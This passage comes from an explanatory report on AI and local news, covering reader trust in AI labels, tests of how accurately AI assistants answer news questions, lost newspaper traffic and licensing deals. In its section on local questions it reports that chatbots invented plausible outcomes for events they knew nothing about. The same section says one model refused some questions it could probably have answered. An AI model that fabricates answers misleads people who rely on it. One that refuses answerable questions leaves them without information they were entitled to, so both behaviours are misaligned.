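American opinion is similar. In a Pew Research Center survey from August 2024, 41 percent of adults thought AI would do a worse job than a journalist of writing a news story, and 19 percent thought it would do better. When Toff and Simon asked their participants much the same question, 40 percent said worse and 11 percent said better.

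Surveys that ask whether people are comfortable with AI news are a weak guide to whether they will use it. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) reports that the share of people across six countries who use AI to get news each week rose from 3 percent in 2024 to 9 percent in 2026. Most people who use AI say they do so because it is faster or easier, and only 21 percent say they use it because they find it more reliable than other sources. A resident who tells a pollster that AI news is a bad idea might still open an AI-written meeting summary that arrives by email.

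Local news organisations have more trust to lose than national ones. Eddy and Shearer of Pew reported in 2025 that 70 percent of Americans had at least some trust in information from local news organisations, down from 80 percent in March of that year, compared with 56 percent for national ones. In a 2026 survey, Americans rated local news as more trustworthy than national news, independent creators or AI chatbots, though few had a great deal of confidence in any of them, according to the American Press Institute's *Don't assume trust, demonstrate it*. Younger people had about as much confidence in creators and chatbots as in traditional outlets.

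These surveys asked about local news in general, not AI-written local news. The experiments suggest that an AI label lowers ratings most among people who trust the news, so a label could hurt a well-regarded local paper more than the average rating implies. But the paper's readers might also give it the benefit of the doubt. Finding out would require an experiment with those readers.

### When silence pays

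Most readers want news organisations to disclose their use of AI. In earlier research by Trusting News, 94 percent wanted journalists to be open about it. In Toff and Simon's experiment, more than 80 percent wanted to be told, including 84 percent of those who had just seen the label that lowered trust. Publishers that disclose their use of AI may therefore lose some trust that they would have kept by saying nothing, at least until readers found out.

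A simple model shows when silence would pay. Let L be the trust a publisher loses by labelling a story, E the trust it loses if someone exposes undisclosed AI use, and p the chance of exposure. Silence costs less on average if:

p × E < L

Toff and Simon's result gives an L of 0.4 points out of 10. If exposure led to a loss of, say, 4 points (a made-up figure), a publisher would lose fewer points on average by not disclosing, as long as the chance of exposure was below 10 percent. For a single story the real chance is probably lower, since the 2025 audit found that newspapers rarely disclose AI text, and few of the undisclosed articles had attracted any attention. But the risk grows with each undisclosed story. If each has an independent 1 percent chance of exposure, a publisher with 100 of them has a 63 percent chance of at least one being exposed (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), and that one may make readers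 doubt the rest.

The best evidence that being exposed for using AI reduces trust more than disclosing it comes from outside journalism. In 2025 Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann published 13 experiments involving people such as professors and managers, and organisations such as investment funds. Those who disclosed that they had used AI lost trust, but those exposed by somebody else lost more. The scandals at CNET and the Chicago Sun-Times do not show whether the same is true of news publishers, because readers learned about the AI and the errors at around the same time.

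Some publishers have decided that they need not tell readers when they use AI. UVA Darden's *AI disclosure dilemma* cites a report by the news outlet Status that Business Insider's rules let journalists use AI extensively without disclosing it. The team behind the Darden article found in 2022 that readers lost trust in stories labelled as AI-assisted even when the material was true. The strongest argument against a bare label is that it can make people doubt a correct account of a council vote because a reporter used software to transcribe the meeting.

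Readers may, however, be right to trust AI-written stories less. If AI-generated articles contain more errors, as Russell and colleagues found, a label that makes readers more cautious gives them useful information. The loss of trust is a problem for the publisher, but hiding the label would leave readers more confident in the same mistakes. Publishing the results of regular accuracy checks would be a better way to regain trust, although none of these experiments tested whether this would reassure readers.

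Failing to label AI-written articles could also harm publishers that do not use AI. In Trusting News's first experiment, people had similarly high confidence in an outlet whether a story had no label or a label saying that no AI was used. Participants probably assumed that a person had written the unlabelled story. If more readers learn how rarely AI-written articles carry a notice, they may stop assuming that, and could lose trust even in a small paper whose staff write everything.

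None of the experiments offered people the choice that residents of a news desert have between a labelled AI story and no story. An invented outlet like Intelligent Press is more like a newly launched AI site than an old local paper, so Toff and Simon's penalty may be a fair estimate for a company entering such a county. But Graefe and Bohlken suggested that readers may be happy to get any news about subjects that nobody else covers. Civic Sunlight could test this in the Maine towns it serves by randomly varying the wording of its AI notices and counting how many subscribers open the next newsletter, follow a link to the recording or cancel.

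## AI assistants as a source of local news

A label can only influence people who open the article, and residents can instead ask an AI assistant, meaning a chatbot or AI search feature that answers questions about the news directly. Assistants now do well on many questions about national and international news, but nobody seems to have tested them properly on local questions, where they have much less published material to draw on. Assistants may also be taking visitors away from the newspapers they rely on, although those papers were losing traffic before most people had used an assistant.

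### How an assistant answers a local question

Suppose a resident asks whether the town council approved a sewer bond on Tuesday. The assistant turns the question into one or more search queries, and a search index returns a list of pages. The assistant adds passages from some of those pages to the prompt, and a language model writes an answer, usually with links.

If a reporter covered the meeting, the model only has to find and rephrase a sentence that contains the answer. If nobody covered it, the search may return the agenda, which lists the bond but not the result of the vote. It may also return a story about a bond from three years ago, or one about a town of the same name in another state. The model can write an equally fluent answer from any of these, much as Prism's software turned old stories into news. The best answer would often be that no source reports the result.

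### The EBU and BBC test

The largest test by journalists comes from the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 questions between 24 May and 10 June 2025. One broadcaster asked them in two languages, for a possible total of 2,760 answers. Journalists rated 2,709 of these without knowing which assistant had written each.

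They rated each answer on accuracy (including that of quotations), sourcing, whether it separated opinion from fact, whether it added opinions that were not in its source, and whether it gave enough context. A factual error counted as significant if it could materially mislead a reader. Overall, 45 percent of the answers had at least one significant problem. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31 percent, followed by accuracy problems at 20 percent. The table shows the results by assistant, with the last two columns calculated from the study's published counts.

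| Assistant | Any significant problem | Sourcing | Facts | Quotations, in answers that had any |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% | 20% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% | 4% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% | 11% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% | 11% |

Gemini accounts for much of the headline figure of 45 percent. It often gave no source or the wrong one, but it had the lowest rate of serious factual errors. Without Gemini, the share of answers with a significant sourcing problem falls from 31 to 18 percent. The 45 percent figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often an assistant misinforms people, although a missing source makes an error harder to catch.

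Some answers were out of date. Waldman (2025), in *How to Solve AI's Community News Problem*, cites ChatGPT's answer that Francis was still pope. Francis had died on 21 April, at least a month before the broadcasters asked.

Several features of the test made it easier than a test on local news would be. The organisers chose stories of global interest that most broadcasters had covered, so there was always coverage to find. Many broadcasters that normally block AI companies' software from their sites lifted those blocks for the test. Each prompt asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which most people don't do when they ask about the news.

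The test also had no human-written answers for comparison, and the reviewers worked for organisations that compete with assistants for audiences. But the BBC's results do not suggest that its reviewers were determined to find fault, because the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51 to 37 percent between its first round of testing and this one.

### Newer models and same-day news

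The EBU does not appear to have repeated its study with 2026 models. The closest substitute is *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), which tested six chatbots over 14 days in February 2026. Each day, software wrote 150 multiple-choice questions from that day's BBC reporting in six languages. The questions covered details such as exact figures, places and times. Gemini 3 Flash got 95.6 percent right and Grok 4 got 95.0 percent, according to *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI*, an account of the study by Stanford's AI institute, HAI.

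The best systems' accuracy fell by 11 to 13 percent, to somewhere between 80 and 85 percent, when the chatbots had to answer in their own words instead of choosing from a list of possible answers. Residents' questions require this kind of answer. The chatbots also did much worse when the question contained a slightly false premise. This could easily happen with a local question, for example if someone asks why the council closed a library that it has only discussed closing.

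The company Forum AI got a less encouraging result when it put more than 3,100 questions on news topics to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Nearly 36 percent of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). Forum AI counted whole answers rather than single facts, so this result does not necessarily conflict with scores of 95 percent. If each fact had an independent 4.4 percent chance of being wrong, 36 percent of ten-fact answers would contain at least one error (1 − 0.956¹⁰). The questions and models also differed, so the match is partly a coincidence.

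### Missing tests of local questions

None of these tests measured accuracy on a council decision, a county's voting rules or a local flood. Some broadcasters in the EBU study added questions on local and national issues, and journalists rated 353 of the answers, but the headline percentages exclude these answers. In Canada, *AI News Audit* (Bridgman and Owen, 2026) tested four companies' models on 2,267 news stories, all from national outlets.

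AI assistants are likely to do worse on local questions. In the February 2026 study, more than 70 percent of errors arose because the chatbot had not retrieved the right information, rather than because it had reasoned badly from what it found. A better language model cannot fix this if the information is not online. The researchers chose the BBC partly because search engines index it well, and they expected less well-indexed sources to produce worse answers.

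The Hindi results show what can happen when a search misses the most relevant publishers. Every chatbot scored lowest in Hindi, with an average of 79 percent against 89 to 91 percent in the other languages, and the models cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. Hindi has a large press, so the problem differs from that of a county without a newspaper. But the results suggest that assistants use whatever sources they can find instead of leaving the question unanswered.

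Assistants in the EBU study declined to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions, or 0.5 percent, down from 3 percent in the BBC's first round. Bridgman and Owen switched off web search and asked models about events that happened after their training ended. ChatGPT and Grok often invented a plausible outcome. Among the companies' cheaper models, Claude was much more likely to refuse, even for some events it had probably seen in training. Residents of a news desert who got a refusal would at least know to ask elsewhere, such as at the town clerk's office.

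Nobody seems to have published a direct test, though one would be fairly cheap. Researchers could pick 50 counties without a newspaper and 50 similar ones with one, take ten recent decisions from each county's official minutes, and ask several assistants about all 1,000. If the assistants did worse on the counties without newspapers, the difference would show how much their answers depend on local reporting.

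Many people in these counties already look for news through search engines, which increasingly place AI answers above the links. beSpacific's *With no local news, those in news deserts turn to social media* reports a survey for Medill of people in news deserts who follow the news daily. Thirty-five percent used search engines for local news, and 42 percent used social media groups. Knowing about the errors in AI answers does not necessarily stop people from using them. Nick Hagar, a researcher at Northwestern University, told Columbia Journalism Review for *AI Versus Accuracy?* (2026) that users "know the answers they are getting are not perfect".

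Local newsrooms can limit the problem by building their own assistants. The Local NewsBot Studio at the University of North Carolina worked with four newsrooms in the southeastern United States on chatbots that answer only from each newsroom's own material. One, from Atlanta Civic Circle, took questions about the city's 2025 elections, according to CISLM's *Why we built an audience-focused research project to test AI chatbots*. Limiting a chatbot to one newsroom's material should prevent it from using a story about the wrong town, but this doesn't help counties that have no newsroom.

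### How many visits newspapers have lost

The Medill Local News Initiative's 2025 report found that monthly page views at the 100 largest newspapers tracked by the analytics company Comscore had fallen by more than 45 percent on average in four years. Traffic had grown at only 11 of the papers. The Japanese trade journalist 久遠 (2026) writes in *米国のニュース砂漠、1年で26郡増加で238郡に 新聞170紙が閉鎖・統合* that the fall by half in the 2026 report also covers four years. The two periods overlap by about three years, so the five-point difference between the declines is not the loss in the most recent year.

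AI cannot explain most of the fall in the 2025 report. Google introduced its AI summaries, AI Overviews, for all American users in May 2024, nearly three years into that period. Fortune (2025) names two older causes: traffic was unusually high at the start because people were looking for pandemic information, and Facebook later showed its users less local news.

Medill's researchers say only that the drop coincided with the spread of AI in search. They add that it has especially hurt product reviews and "evergreen" articles, which stay useful for months. These articles bring in much advertising money, so an assistant could reduce the income that pays for council coverage even if it never answers a question about the council.

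### AI's share of the fall

Newer figures for the largest American news sites make it possible to estimate how much of the loss came through search. Tobitt (2026), in *Traffic to 10 biggest US news websites down a third*, gives total visits to 50 sites and the average share that came from search, 32 percent in July 2024 and 30 percent in July 2026. Multiplying the two gives the approximate number of search visits:

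| Monthly visits to 50 sites | July 2024 | July 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All visits | 4.9 billion | 3.1 billion | −37% |
| From search | 1.57 billion | 0.93 billion | −41% |
| From everywhere else | 3.33 billion | 2.17 billion | −35% |

Search therefore accounts for about 640 million of the 1.8 billion lost visits. Even if AI summaries had caused the entire drop in search traffic, they would explain only a little over a third of the loss. If search traffic had fallen only as fast as traffic from other sources, the loss would have been about 90 million visits, or 5 percent, smaller.

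The true share could be above or below this range. Someone who asks ChatGPT instead of opening a newspaper's home page reduces the paper's direct traffic, but this calculation does not attribute that loss to AI. Assistants send few of these people back, supplying 0.4 percent of visits to the 50 sites in July 2026.

The choice of starting date makes the decline look steeper. News sites were unusually busy in July 2024, when a gunman shot Donald Trump and Joe Biden withdrew from the presidential election. Visits in July 2026 were down 37 percent from that month, but only about 22 percent from July 2023. Figures from Chartbeat, an analytics company that tracks more than 2,500 websites, show the same effect. Google search traffic to American publishers fell by 38 percent in the year after November 2024, the month of the election, but by only 22 percent from May 2023, according to PPC Land's *Media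 leaders expect 43% more traffic losses as AI reshapes journalism*.

Better evidence that summaries reduce clicks comes from the Pew Research Center, which tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. Users clicked an ordinary search result in 8 percent of visits when Google showed an AI summary, and in 15 percent when it did not. They clicked a link inside the summary in only 1 percent of visits where one appeared. Google tends to show summaries for certain kinds of question, particularly longer ones, so the summary may not have caused the whole difference. When the EBU's researchers tried their own questions in 2025, Google often gave no summary for current news.

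Bridgman and Owen tested more directly whether an answer can replace an article. They asked assistants with web search about 140 Canadian news articles from February 2026. ChatGPT's answers covered enough of the original reporting to reduce the need to visit the source in 54 percent of cases, and Gemini's did so in 81 percent. About half the answers linked to a Canadian news site, but only 28 percent named a Canadian source in the text. The researchers relied partly on a language model for these judgements and did not observe whether anyone skipped the article as a result.

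Paywalls made little difference, because assistants could usually find a free version of the same story. A weekly that is the only outlet covering its council might be better protected until another site rewrites its story.

Most of these traffic figures come from large publishers, and small ones may be losing more. PPC Land's *News sites are dying* cites Chartbeat data from March 2026 showing that small publishers had lost 60 percent of their search traffic, though small publishers are not necessarily local newspapers.

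### The feared loop

Many people in journalism fear that these losses will cause further losses. Newspapers lose income and cut reporters, so fewer original facts appear online. Assistants then rely more on rewritten or false text, while their answers keep readers away from the remaining papers. Researchers have measured some of these steps but not the whole cycle.

The loss of reporters is the best documented step. Rebuild Local News (2026) put it at 75 percent over 20 years in testimony to a Senate committee. Researchers have also begun to look at whether assistants use machine-written pages, and *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) audits the citations of AI search engines for signs of them. Citing a machine-written page does not prove that the answer was wrong, or that a reporter's version was available.

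| Step in the loop | What researchers have measured | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Newspapers lose reporters | The number of reporters over 20 years | How many jobs AI cost |
| Fewer original facts appear online | Original local articles at 27 Reach papers in Britain | A similar count for American counties |
| Machine-written text takes their place | AI text in American newspapers and its accuracy | Whether it replaced reporting |
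| Assistants use that text | Citations of AI-generated pages | Answers to local questions |
| Readers stop visiting newspapers | Clicks on Google results with and without a summary | Visits to small local papers |
| Lost visits lead to job cuts | Falling traffic and falling employment, separately | The effect of one on the other |

The last step in this loop may be weaker than it looks. Suppose a weekly earns 20 percent of its income from web advertising and loses 40 percent of its visits to AI. Its total income would fall by 8 percent (0.2 × 0.4), which is serious for a paper with thin margins but equivalent to less than one job in a newsroom of ten. A digital-only site that earns 80 percent of its income from web advertising would lose 32 percent. The loop should therefore threaten free, advertising-funded sites more than papers that live on print subscriptions and public notices.

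The loop would also slow down if worse answers sent people back to a local paper. For that to happen, readers would have to notice the errors and still have a local paper. They may also blame the paper for the assistant's mistakes. In BBC research cited by the EBU, 42 percent of British adults said they would trust the original news source less if an AI summary of its story contained errors.

### Licensing money and who receives it

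AI companies could break the loop by paying for the reporting they use. Waldman, who runs Rebuild Local News, argues that investing in local news is in the companies' financial interest because their products need reliable information. Several companies already pay news organisations, but little of the money goes to places that are short of reporters.

| Payer | Amount | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
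| OpenAI, 2024 | Reportedly more than $250 million over five years | News Corp, owner of the *Wall Street Journal* |
| Amazon, 2025 | Reportedly $20–25 million a year | New York Times |
| OpenAI, 2023 | $5 million, plus up to $5 million in software credits | American Journalism Project, which funds nonprofit local newsrooms |
| OpenAI and Microsoft, 2024 | $5 million, plus $5 million in software credits | A Lenfest Institute programme for city news organisations |

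The payments to News Corp and the New York Times are for the use of their journalism, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported both amounts. The other two are grants, largely for experiments with AI. The Lenfest programme, for example, pays newsrooms to hire specialists who develop AI tools. Microsoft's $500,000 for reporting jobs in rural Washington state is closer to what Waldman has in mind.

News Corp's licensing deal is worth about $50 million a year, partly in credits. A similar sum, $47.6 million, would pay for two reporters in each of the 238 American news deserts for a year, if each reporter costs $100,000. But licensing pays for journalism that already exists, so a county without a newspaper has nothing to license. Established publishers can also miss out. By March 2026, according to Bridgman and Owen, no Canadian news organisation had a deal comparable to those in the United States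 and Britain, and the major Canadian publishers were suing instead.

Paying for new reporting also has a free-rider problem. If OpenAI funded a reporter in McKinley County and the stories were free to read, Google's and Anthropic's assistants could use them too. OpenAI could demand exclusive access, but residents would then need its product to find out what their council had done. The companies could avoid this by contributing to a shared fund in proportion to how much their assistants are used, though each would still prefer the others to pay.
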